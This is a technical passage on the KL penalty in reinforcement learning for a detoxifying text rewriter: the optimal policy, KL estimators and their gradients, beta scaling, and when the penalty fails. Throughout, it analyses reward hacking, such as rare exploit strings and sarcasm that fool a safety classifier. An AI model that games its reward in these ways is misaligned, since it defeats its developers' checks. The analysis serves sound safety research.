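They tested each model by having it continue 400 toxic comments. The average toxicity of the continuations fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and from 0.163 to 0.115 for one with 125 million. For the largest, GPT-J with 6 billion, it fell only from 0.170 to 0.151. The standard error of that last difference is about 0.02 if one treats the two sets of continuations as independent, so the drop could be due to chance. The larger models were also hard to train and collapsed easily when the learning rate was too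 high. The developers report no measure of fluency and recommend that future work check how detoxification affects the fairness and diversity of the output.

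## What the KL penalty does to the best possible rewriter

A training run can go wrong because the objective favours bad rewrites or because training never finds the good ones. Knowing which policy perfect training would produce helps distinguish these two cases. That policy, π*, maximises E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) and has an exact formula.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single source text, so that a policy is just a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible rewrite y. The objective is

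Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

and the probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition in the standard way, by adding the term λ·(Σ π(y) − 1) and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The number λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is the same for every text. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives

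π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the base model reweighted by reward. Each text starts from its base probability and gets a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, faster if β is small. Dividing by Z cancels any constant added to the reward.

Putting the formula back into the objective gives

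E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to reducing the distance to π*. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) treats the penalised reward as a sensible measure for comparing training methods.

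The formula is older than its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory by Kappen and Todorov in 2005 and 2007, and also gives the condition for it to hold, which is that Z must be finite. This is certain for s and log s, which have upper limits. The log-odds have none, so Z may be infinite, and then the objective has no maximum at all. (Some of the proofs that the penalty can fail concern rewards of this kind.)

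For the three library rewrites, with s as the reward, the optimal policies are as follows.

| β | Faithful | Off-topic | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 42.6% | 55.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 84.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.01, the half-degenerate policy from the earlier comparison had an objective of 0.949. The optimal policy reaches 0.962, mostly by producing the off-topic sentence. Gibberish becomes more likely than the off-topic sentence only when β falls below about 0.0055.

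The ratio of two texts' probabilities at the optimum does not involve Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b))·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two samples are equally common but the proxy reward is higher for the worse one, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. For the rewriter, the ratio also shows that a larger β can shrink the effect of such an error but not reverse it. The classifier scores the off-topic sentence 0.07 above the faithful one, so at every β the optimal rewriter produces the off-topic sentence more often, relative to the faithful one, than the base model did.

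### The Bayesian reading

Suppose the reward is log s and β is 1. Since exp(log s) is s, the optimal policy π*(y) becomes π0(y)·s(y)/Z, where Z is the average of s over the base model's rewrites. This is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and s, the probability that the classifier judges the text safe, as the likelihood. So π* is the distribution of the base model's rewrites given that the classifier judges them safe.

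*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the whole penalised objective from Bayesian inference. It introduces a yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" for each text is exp(r). This is a valid probability only if r is never above zero, which is true of log s. Maximising the penalised reward is then variational inference, the search for the policy closest to a posterior distribution that is too complicated to write down directly.

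A program can sample from the same distribution without any training. It has the base model write rewrites, keeping each with probability s, until one is kept. In the library example this takes 1.08 attempts on average and produces the faithful version 58% of the time, the off-topic one 41% and the degenerate one 1%. These proportions are almost the same as the base model's because the classifier rates all three versions as safe.

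With log s as the reward and some other β, a rewrite's weight is multiplied by s^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is s¹⁰, so a rewrite with s = 0.9 keeps about 35% of its weight and one with s = 0.5 keeps about a thousandth. This counts the one classifier's verdict, including any mistake in it, ten times, whereas s¹⁰ would be the right factor if ten independent classifiers had all judged the text safe.

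Korbak and colleagues conclude that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse. They argue that the penalty is therefore part of the definition of the desired model, because it makes training update a whole distribution instead of searching for one best text. They also observe that reinforcement learning without a divergence term leads to degeneration, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well.

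The Bayesian argument explains well what the objective means but, as its proponents acknowledge, gives little help in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy reaches a given KL divergence.

### What a safer rewriter costs in nats

With hard labels, the optimum is easy to calculate. Suppose 60% of the base model's rewrites of some comment are safe and get a reward of 1, while the other 40% get 0. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a safe rewrite, which start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the odds rise to 4.1, so 80% of the rewrites are safe. The KL divergence is

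0.803·log(0.803/0.6) + 0.197·log(0.197/0.4) = 0.09 nats

At β = 0.1, the odds that a rewrite is safe rise by a factor of about 22,000. More than 99.99% of the rewrites are then safe, and the KL divergence is about 0.51 nats.

This calculation depends only on how probability is split between safe and unsafe rewrites. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) decomposes the KL divergence exactly into one term for the split between good and bad outputs and other terms for changes within each class. All safe rewrites have the same reward, so the optimum does not change their relative probabilities. The same is true of unsafe rewrites, so the within-class terms are zero.

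Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence while they trained an assistant. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account left this unexplained. For optimal policies close to the base model, the formula does imply a square root, because the gain in reward is about √(2·V·KL), where V is the variance of the reward under the base model. In the same example, V is 0.24, and the approximation gives a gain of 0.21 at 0.09 nats, against a true gain of 0.20. This does not show that a real run would follow the same rule far from the base model.

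Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, solves the hard-label formula for the β that gives a chosen share of valid outputs. For a share of 90%, β has to be 0.23 if the base model starts at 10% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%, while a base model that starts at 90% needs no training. He suggests that engineers choose the share and calculate β from it, because the same β gives a different share for each base model. For a rewriter, the share also depends on the source text. At β = 1, the share of safe rewrites rises from 95% to 98% for a mild comment, but only from 5% to about 13% for a vicious one.

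As β approaches zero, the cost in the 60% example approaches −log 0.6 = 0.51 nats and goes no higher. This is a case of a general rule. Let A be any set of texts, with total base probability q, and let the policy write only texts in A. For each of these texts, π0(y) equals q times π0(y|A), the base model's probability of writing y given that it writes something in A. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

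KL(π‖π0) = −log q + KL(π‖π0(·|A))

The last term cannot be negative, and it is zero when the policy keeps the base model's proportions within A. So the minimum KL divergence needed to move all probability onto a set with base probability q is −log q. That is 0.51 nats for q = 0.6, 4.6 nats for q = 0.01 and 20.7 nats for q = 10⁻⁹. This minimum rises slowly as q falls, with a set a thousand times rarer requiring only 6.9 nats more.

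### A rare exploit

The rule gives a rough test of whether reward hacking increases the reward minus the KL penalty. Suppose nearly all of the base model's rewrites are sound and score s = 0.9, but the classifier gives 1.0 to certain strange strings. The base model writes one of these strings once in a billion attempts. Switching to them adds 0.1 in reward and a KL penalty of 20.7·β, so the gain equals the penalty at β = 0.1/20.7, or about 0.0048.

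| β | Share of exploits in the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002% |
| 0.006 | 1.7% |
| 0.0048 | 53% |
| 0.004 | 98.6% |
| 0.0019 | over 99.99% |

The optimum goes from harmless to disastrous over a narrow range of β. An engineer who gets good results at 0.01 has little warning of what the optimum looks like at 0.005. A value of 0.0019 is realistic, since researchers have trained a rewriter with a coefficient of about that size.

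The break-even β also depends on the reward scale. With log s it is 0.0051, almost the same as with s. With the log-odds, an exploit that scores 0.9999 earns 7.0 more reward than a sound rewrite, so the break-even β is 0.34.

This analysis describes the optimum, which finite training may not reach. The policy gradient can reinforce only strings that the policy has sampled. If the policy stays near the base model, a run of 1,000 steps with 512 samples each has about one chance in 2,000 of sampling a string that the base model writes once in a billion attempts. The run would therefore probably end with sound rewrites, even at β = 0.0019, where their penalised reward is 0.06 below the maximum.

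However, milder versions of an exploit may also raise the score. If one superfluous "thank you" raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 and a second raises it to 0.94, the policy can reach the full exploit in steps, each common enough to sample. A good result at a small β may therefore occur only because training did not find the exploit, and a longer run with the same settings could find it.

### Why the penalty protects fluency but not meaning

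In the library example, the penalty worked against gibberish because the base model seldom wrote it. The penalty can be much larger for longer gibberish. If each token of a particular twenty-token string has a base probability of 0.001, the string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and the penalty is β times 138 nats. A gain of 0.1 in s outweighs that penalty only if β is below about 0.0007.

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π0), rises much more than the reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π), when the policy sometimes writes text that the base model almost never would. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates this with a bell curve as the base model and a policy that puts 5% of its probability on a second bump six standard deviations away, where the base model produces almost nothing. In a policy that had otherwise drifted only slightly, the bump raised KL(π‖π0) from 0.04 to 0.75, while KL(π0‖π) rose only to 0.09.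 Moving the bump further away increased KL(π‖π0) roughly with the square of the distance and left KL(π0‖π) flat. Bell curves are much simpler than text, but the same reason applies to both: KL(π‖π0) averages over what the policy writes, so it includes the new gibberish, while KL(π0‖π) averages over what the base model writes and hardly includes it.

The KL penalty does not fully protect even fluency. Three odd tokens with probability 0.001 each form an exploit with a probability of one in a billion, and attaching them to an otherwise normal rewrite adds 20.7 nats of KL, however long the rewrite is. Repetition can also incur a smaller penalty than one might expect, because once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, language models often give another repetition a high probability. Most of the penalty then comes from the first few repeats.

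The KL penalty doesn't directly protect meaning, because it measures distance from the base model, not from the source text. Moving all probability onto the off-topic library sentence gives a KL divergence of only −log 0.39 = 0.94 nats, since the base model already writes that sentence often. A small edit can also change the meaning without adding much KL divergence. Suppose the base model follows "The mayor should" with "resign" half the time and with "stay" 5% of the time. A policy that always writes "stay" reverses the complaint with a KL divergence of 3 nats, and the result is just as fluent.

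A rewriter built from an assistant can also refuse instead of rewriting, and incur little KL penalty. Refusals are fluent and inoffensive, and the assistant may already produce them readily when the source text is abusive. If the base model used by Yu and colleagues was already inclined to refuse, the penalty would do little to prevent the refusals they got from reinforcement learning alone.

The base model is conditioned on the source text, so the KL penalty indirectly gives the meaning some protection, and more so when the base model is more faithful. If supervised training had reduced the off-topic sentence's probability from 39% to 0.9%, a rewriter that always produced that sentence would have a KL divergence of 4.7 nats from the base model instead of 0.94. This is one more reason to start with supervised training on good pairs.

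A similarity term in the reward protects meaning more directly. Suppose the three library rewrites have similarity scores of m = 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward is log s + log m. At β = 1, the optimal policy weights each text by s·m and writes the faithful version 86% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost always writes the faithful version. When the reward was log s alone, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 made the off-topic sentence more common. Whether a weak penalty helps or harms depends on whether the reward ranks the texts correctly.

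### Loss of variety

It matters that a rewriter can produce different rewrites of the same comment, even though a person who wants to tone the comment down needs only one good one. Korbak and colleagues concede some merit in the view that variety is unnecessary for tasks such as translation and summarisation, but they reply that the spread of a model's outputs shows how uncertain it is, and that choosing from many samples often gives a better result than taking the single most probable text. Variety also matters during training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewrites.

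*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalised objective itself causes mode collapse, in which a model keeps only one or a few of the kinds of output it could produce. On this view, collapse is often the correct solution to that objective, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

Part of their argument depends on the exponential in the formula for π*. If two equally common rewrites score 0.95 and 0.96, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy produces the second about 22,000 times as often as the first. Such a small difference in score is probably noise, so the policy loses variety without improving. This part of the argument is sound and applies directly to a rewriter with a graded score.

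*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every text that the base model can write. The probability is indeed nonzero, but this offers little protection because it can be tiny. In the rare-exploit example at β = 0.0019, the sound rewrites have a probability of about one in 70 trillion.

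GX-Chen and colleagues' other argument concerns equal rewards, such as hard labels. They point out that the optimal policy keeps the base model's proportions among the good outputs, so lowering β never helps a rare good answer catch up with a common one. This is also correct, but "collapse" is a misleading word for it, because the optimal policy is narrow only if the base model's safe outputs were already narrow.

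Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent problem in training on tasks with checkable answers: accuracy on a single attempt goes up, but the chance of finding a right answer in many attempts goes down. With hard labels, the exact optimum raises the share of right answers for every question, so it also raises the chance of at least one right answer in any number of attempts. In the 60% example, the chance of a safe rewrite in two attempts goes from 84% to 96% at β = 1. The decline must therefore come from training that falls short of the optimum, and several studies suggest how this happens.

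One explanation is that samples are limited. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO gives larger updates to whichever of two correct answers is already more common, so the gap grows. Once an answer is too rare to appear in the samples, GRPO can no longer reinforce it. With four samples per group, a safe rewrite with a probability of 5% appears in only 19% of groups.

Dymetman adds that a real model may be unable to represent the optimum. He tested this on strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a string was valid if its first and last tokens matched. The policy could base its choice of the last token only on the middle one, so it could not learn the rule properly. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The base model conditioned on validity would have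 given the other six valid strings about 49%. Policies of the same type could come much closer to that distribution, but the closest one, measured by the opposite KL divergence, produced valid strings only 39% of the time. Dymetman also found that a model able to represent the optimum still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem substantially, which suggests lowering β in stages.

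Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the divergence that training implicitly minimises, KL(π‖π*), which lets a policy match some regions of π* and neglect others. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a simple case. If π* consists of separate clusters and the policy can reproduce only one, the divergence is −log of that cluster's share. It is therefore lowest for the largest cluster, and missing the others adds nothing further. This explanation is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, because a policy can fail to cover a broad π*, and π* can also be narrow to begin with.

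Changing the penalty to KL(π0‖π) may not restore variety, since GX-Chen and colleagues find that its optimum can be narrow too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and derives a bound on how much variety remains. Suppose the best strategy has a base probability of 10% and scores 0.1 more than each of the others. At β = 0.01, the others together keep at most 9% under KL(π0‖π), compared with 0.04% under the usual penalty. The alternative still loses variety, but far more slowly.

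As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks an anchor, a good output that the base model writes often, and raises the reward of rarer good outputs until they are as probable as the anchor at the optimum. For a good text y and an anchor a, the new reward is r(a) + β·log(π0(a)/π0(y)). They report more variety with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

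MARA carries a risk for a rewriter trained against a safety classifier. It offsets the low probability of good outputs under the base model, but that low probability is also what kept rare exploits in check. If a high classifier score is all that makes an output "good", a one-in-a-billion string that scores 1.0 also counts as good. At β = 0.01, the optimum of the plain objective gives such strings 0.002% of the probability. With MARA, each one would be as probable at the optimum as the most ordinary sound rewrite.

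## How the KL penalty is calculated during training

The KL divergence is easy to calculate by hand when there are only three possible rewrites. But a rewriter with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, too many for any program to sum over. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from the texts that the policy samples. The estimate takes little computation because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log(π/π0) is a sum over its tokens. The program runs the base model over the sampled rewrite and compares the two models' probabilities for each token.

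### Three estimators

Let w be the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are now in common use:

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½(log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

Suppose the policy samples token A, which has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the base model. Then w is 0.5, and the estimates are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. To tell which is best, we also need to consider the other tokens the policy could sample. If the only other token is B, with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the base model, the true KL divergence is 0.144 nats.

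| Estimator | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

k1 has the right mean but is very noisy, and it is negative whenever the base model likes the token better than the policy does. k2 is much steadier but 12% too high on average. k3 has the right mean and the least noise. It works because w averages one over the policy's own samples, so adding w − 1 leaves the mean alone while offsetting most of the swings in −log w. It is also never negative, since log w never exceeds w − 1.

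Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, k1 was only slightly noisier than the others, with a standard deviation of 2 times the true value compared with about 1.7, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

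On whole texts, k3 can be far worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured how far a GPT-2 model had moved after training to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. k3 did badly because of negative reviews, which the base model wrote often and the trained policy almost never wrote. If the policy writes a text once in a million attempts and the base model once in a hundred, w is 10,000, so k3 is about 9,990 while k1 is −9.2. Amini and colleagues attribute the low k3 average to numerical instability. The average would also be low if the samples simply missed such texts. The k3 and k1 averages differ by the mean of w − 1, so the gap of 0.48 means that w averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of its expected value of 1. Training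 programs usually apply k3 token by token, where w is seldom so extreme.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text and adds up the results. This is feasible because both models already calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is correct on average, is never negative, and was 6.76 ± 0.11 on the same test. They also trained 18 models with this estimator and 18 with k1, using a sentiment classifier's logit as the reward and values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

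### In the reward or in the loss

Classic PPO subtracts β·k1 from the reward of each token and adds the scorer's output at the end of the text. Hugging Face's TRL library does this with a default β of 0.05. GRPO instead adds β·k3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Training then differentiates the penalty along with the rest of the loss, which changes the penalty's effect.

A change in the policy's weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each text, and it changes how often the policy writes each text. The gradient therefore has two parts:

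∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

Differentiating k in the loss gives only the first part, and putting k in the reward only the second, so an estimator can have the right mean and still produce the wrong gradient. In the two-token example, the true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to A's logit is 0.275, and the estimators give the following values:

| Estimator | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
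|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the results for the loss in general. The gradient of k1 is just ∇log π, whose average is zero for the same reason that a baseline has no effect on the average update. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty. The gradient of k2 is log(π/π0)·∇log π, which is right on average even though k2 itself is biased. With k3, the average is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL; other papers call it the forward KL.)

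In the table, k3 in the loss looks almost right because the two divergences nearly agree while the policy is close to the base model. They differ more as the policy moves away. If the policy gives a token a probability of one half and the base model gives it one in a million, the true gradient is 3.45, but k3 in the loss gives 0.50. Its push against a sampled token is proportional to 1 − w, which can't exceed one, whereas the push from k1 in the reward is proportional to −log w, which keeps growing as the token becomes less likely under the base model. GRPO's version of the penalty should therefore be weaker against gibberish.

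How much weaker can be seen from the optimum under KL(π0‖π), which Tang and Munos give as

π(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the earlier one-in-a-billion exploit at β = 0.01. The usual penalty held it to 0.002% of the optimal policy, but under KL(π0‖π) it gets 90%. It takes over half the probability once β falls below 0.05, and its rarity makes almost no difference. These figures are only a guide to GRPO, which applies k3 to each token of the policy's own texts. Tang and Munos show that this isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole texts.

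A related mistake is to differentiate a separate loss for each token, which ignores that token's effect on later ones. An early token can lead the rewrite into a passage where the policy and the base model differ greatly, and the penalty on that token should reflect this. Subtracting the penalty from the reward accounts for this effect, provided that each token's penalty counts all the divergence that follows.

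### Does the choice matter in practice?

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence, presumably because the model stayed close to where it started. To test larger distances from the starting model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and the gradient for whole texts did better still. They describe the common implementation as a bug rather than a design choice.

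*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
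| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Training collapsed with k3 in the reward because the average gradient of this penalty is the correct gradient minus that of the swapped divergence. When the policy is close to the base model, the two nearly cancel, which is why the two-token example gave only 0.025. When it is far from the base model, the penalty can push it further away. Suppose the policy has cut A's probability to 0.01, while the base model still gives it 0.25. Whenever the policy samples A, the k3 penalty is 20.8, so the policy learns to write A even less often. TRL's PPO trainer uses k1 by default but also offers k3. Because it subtracts the penalty from the reward, an engineer who chooses k3 for its low noise gets the configuration that collapsed.

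Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores, in relative terms, by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject, compared with the other configuration. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap by the models' entropy or their distance from the base model. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also worked better than its usual form.

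These tasks have answers that a program can check, so there was little reward hacking for the penalty to prevent. Accuracy fell as β rose, and in another test, on predicting the output of code, the run with no penalty did best. The experiments therefore show which implementations train well, but not which would stop a rewriter from exploiting a safety classifier. The penalty did help when the samples came from out-of-date copies of the policy. Training was unstable without it, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it.

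### What a value of β means

Published coefficients vary by a factor of a thousand among the experiments above, but a coefficient means little without the scale of the reward. The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the coefficient β only through r/β, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. Since the optimal policy can't have a worse objective than the base model, its KL divergence is at most its gain in reward divided by β. With s as the reward, the gain is at most 1, so β = 0.05 limits the divergence to 20 nats. With the log-odds as the reward, a gain of 14 raises that limit to 280 nats at the same β.

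GRPO complicates this by dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation, σ. If the penalty sits in the loss, the division does not touch it, and the update for one source text follows

(1/σ)·∇E[r] − β·∇KL = (1/σ)·(∇E[r] − βσ·∇KL)

In units of the original reward, the coefficient is therefore βσ. For the group of library rewrites that included an insult, σ was 0.28. When another harmless sentence replaced the insult, σ was 0.034. With β fixed at 0.1, the effective coefficient falls from 0.028 to 0.0034. The penalty is then weakest relative to the reward when every rewrite is safe and the remaining differences in score are mostly noise or classifier error. If the scores become exactly equal, the reward has no effect and the penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model. Because σ differs between source texts, the effective coefficient varies during the run.

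Subtracting the penalty before dividing by σ avoids this, because σ then divides both the reward and the penalty. But when all the classifier scores in a group are equal, only the penalties differ, and the division turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so β keeps its ordinary meaning.

Engineers can also set a target KL divergence and have the program adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some of their 2019 experiments. After each batch, their program calculated the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 6 nats and the KL is 9, the error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 batches. This method makes the reward's scale less important, because when a larger reward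 moves the policy further from the reference model, β rises to compensate. TRL's current PPO settings include only a fixed coefficient.

A KL target has a drawback that a fixed β avoids. If the policy has learned everything useful within 1 nat, a controller with a target of 6 keeps lowering β until the KL reaches 6 nats. The target also limits only the average KL. A policy at 6 nats could write the one-in-a-billion exploit about 32% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model.

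### Replacing the reference model

For a rewriter that has had supervised training, the reference is usually the supervised model, not the general model it was trained from. Some engineers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which is called a reference reset. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/k. Resets therefore weaken the penalty in steps. In the exploit example with β = 0.01, the exploit's share under the usual penalty would be 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and 99.99% after three. The logged KL divergence would drop to zero at each reset, so an engineer should also measure the distance from the original model throughout training.

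Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nevertheless found that resets improved a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Resetting has the same optimum as using a smaller β, so any advantage over lowering β must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. At a sharp peak, very similar texts get very different scores, and the scorer is probably wrong about some of them. Their proof assumes continuous outputs, which text is not, and they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

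### Clipped ratios and restricted sampling

A few sampled texts with extreme values of log(π/π0) can dominate a batch, so some programs clip the value to between −τ and τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound on the sampling error that is proportional to 1 + 2βτ. At β = 0.1, raising τ from 10 to 20 raises this factor from 3 to 5. A low τ gives steadier estimates but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

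For a rewriter, the change matters most for gibberish. The penalty is flat beyond the threshold τ, so a text at 138 nats is penalized no more than one at τ. With τ = 10, the penalty on the rare exploit falls from 20.7β to 10β, and the β at which the penalty cancels the exploit's gain in reward rises from 0.0048 to 0.01.

Estimates are also wrong when the program restricts sampling, for instance to the policy's most probable tokens, but scores the tokens with the unrestricted probabilities. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the base model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.05. If the sampler never picks the third token, k1 averages −0.11, because the samples leave out the only token to which the policy gives a higher probability than the base model does. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the reward, so the program then rewards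 the policy for differing from the base model.

A KL divergence can't be negative. A small batch can give a negative k1 by chance, but an average that stays below zero over many samples is a sign of this error. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Switching to k3 would remove the negative sign but not the error. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* says that k3 stays non-negative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the three-token example, k3 averages 0.01, which makes it look as if the policy has hardly moved.

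## What the mathematics says about when the penalty fails

A rewriter can over-optimise even when the program calculates the KL penalty correctly. This can happen if the classifier makes mistakes on text that the base model writes fairly often, if extreme reward values are not rare enough, or if the base model itself allows behaviour that no human writer would show.

### Common errors are cheap

Suppose a classifier has learned to detect insulting words and therefore passes sarcasm. It gives "What a triumph for the mayor, closing a library he never learned to use" a score of 0.99, and it gives sound rewrites of the same comment 0.90. The base model writes such sarcasm 1% of the time and sound rewrites otherwise. By the −log q rule, a policy can write only sarcasm at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model. That is less than the divergence of about 6.8 nats for the film-review model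 that Amini and colleagues tested, which is enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the base model produces once in 860 attempts.

A partial shift requires even less KL divergence, since one nat is enough to raise the share of sarcasm from 1% to 36%. The optimal policy writes sarcasm 6% of the time at β = 0.05, half the time at about 0.02 and 99% of the time at 0.01. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, a mistaken verdict from the classifier counts as much as a correct one.

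Limited sampling would probably keep a training run from finding a one-in-a-billion exploit, but it gives no protection against sarcasm, because a batch of 512 rewrites has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one sarcastic sentence.

Wrongly passing a sarcastic rewrite does not make the policy favour it over sound rewrites of the same comment unless it also scores higher. With hard labels, the two score the same and keep their base proportions relative to each other. If the base model's rewrites are 60% sound, 39% recognisably abusive and 1% sarcastic, sarcasm never exceeds 1.6% of the optimal policy's output, however small β is. The danger is in comments that are hard to rewrite. If only 0.5% of the rewrites are sound and 1% are sarcastic, the optimal policy at a very small β writes sarcasm two-thirds of the time. Such comments are not unusual, since about two-thirds of the toxic German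 comments mentioned earlier had no civil version.

Tang and colleagues prove a general bound on this kind of damage. The proxy objective and the true objective subtract the same KL penalty, so the penalty cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the scorer's average error on the texts that the policy writes. This is at most the root-mean-square error on the texts used to train the scorer, multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where

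χ²(π‖π0) = E[π(y|x)/π0(y|x) − 1]

is the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the policy's texts. (The bound assumes that the scorer learned from the base model's texts. If it learned from replies to different prompts, a second factor multiplies the first.) For a policy that has moved entirely onto the sarcasm, 1 + χ² is 1/0.01 = 100, and the multiplier is 10. Suppose the classifier overrates sarcasm by 0.9 and is exactly right about everything else. Its root-mean-square error on the base model's rewrites is then only 0.09, but its average error on the policy's rewrites is 0.9, which is as bad as the bound allows.

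### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) times that probability grows without limit for every positive t. For example, suppose the base model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, which gives a mean reward of 2. Each row of the table describes a policy that makes rewards above some threshold more common and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions.

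| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in 10⁶ | 1% | 0.082 | 20 |
| 100,000 | one in 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 0.015 | 200 |
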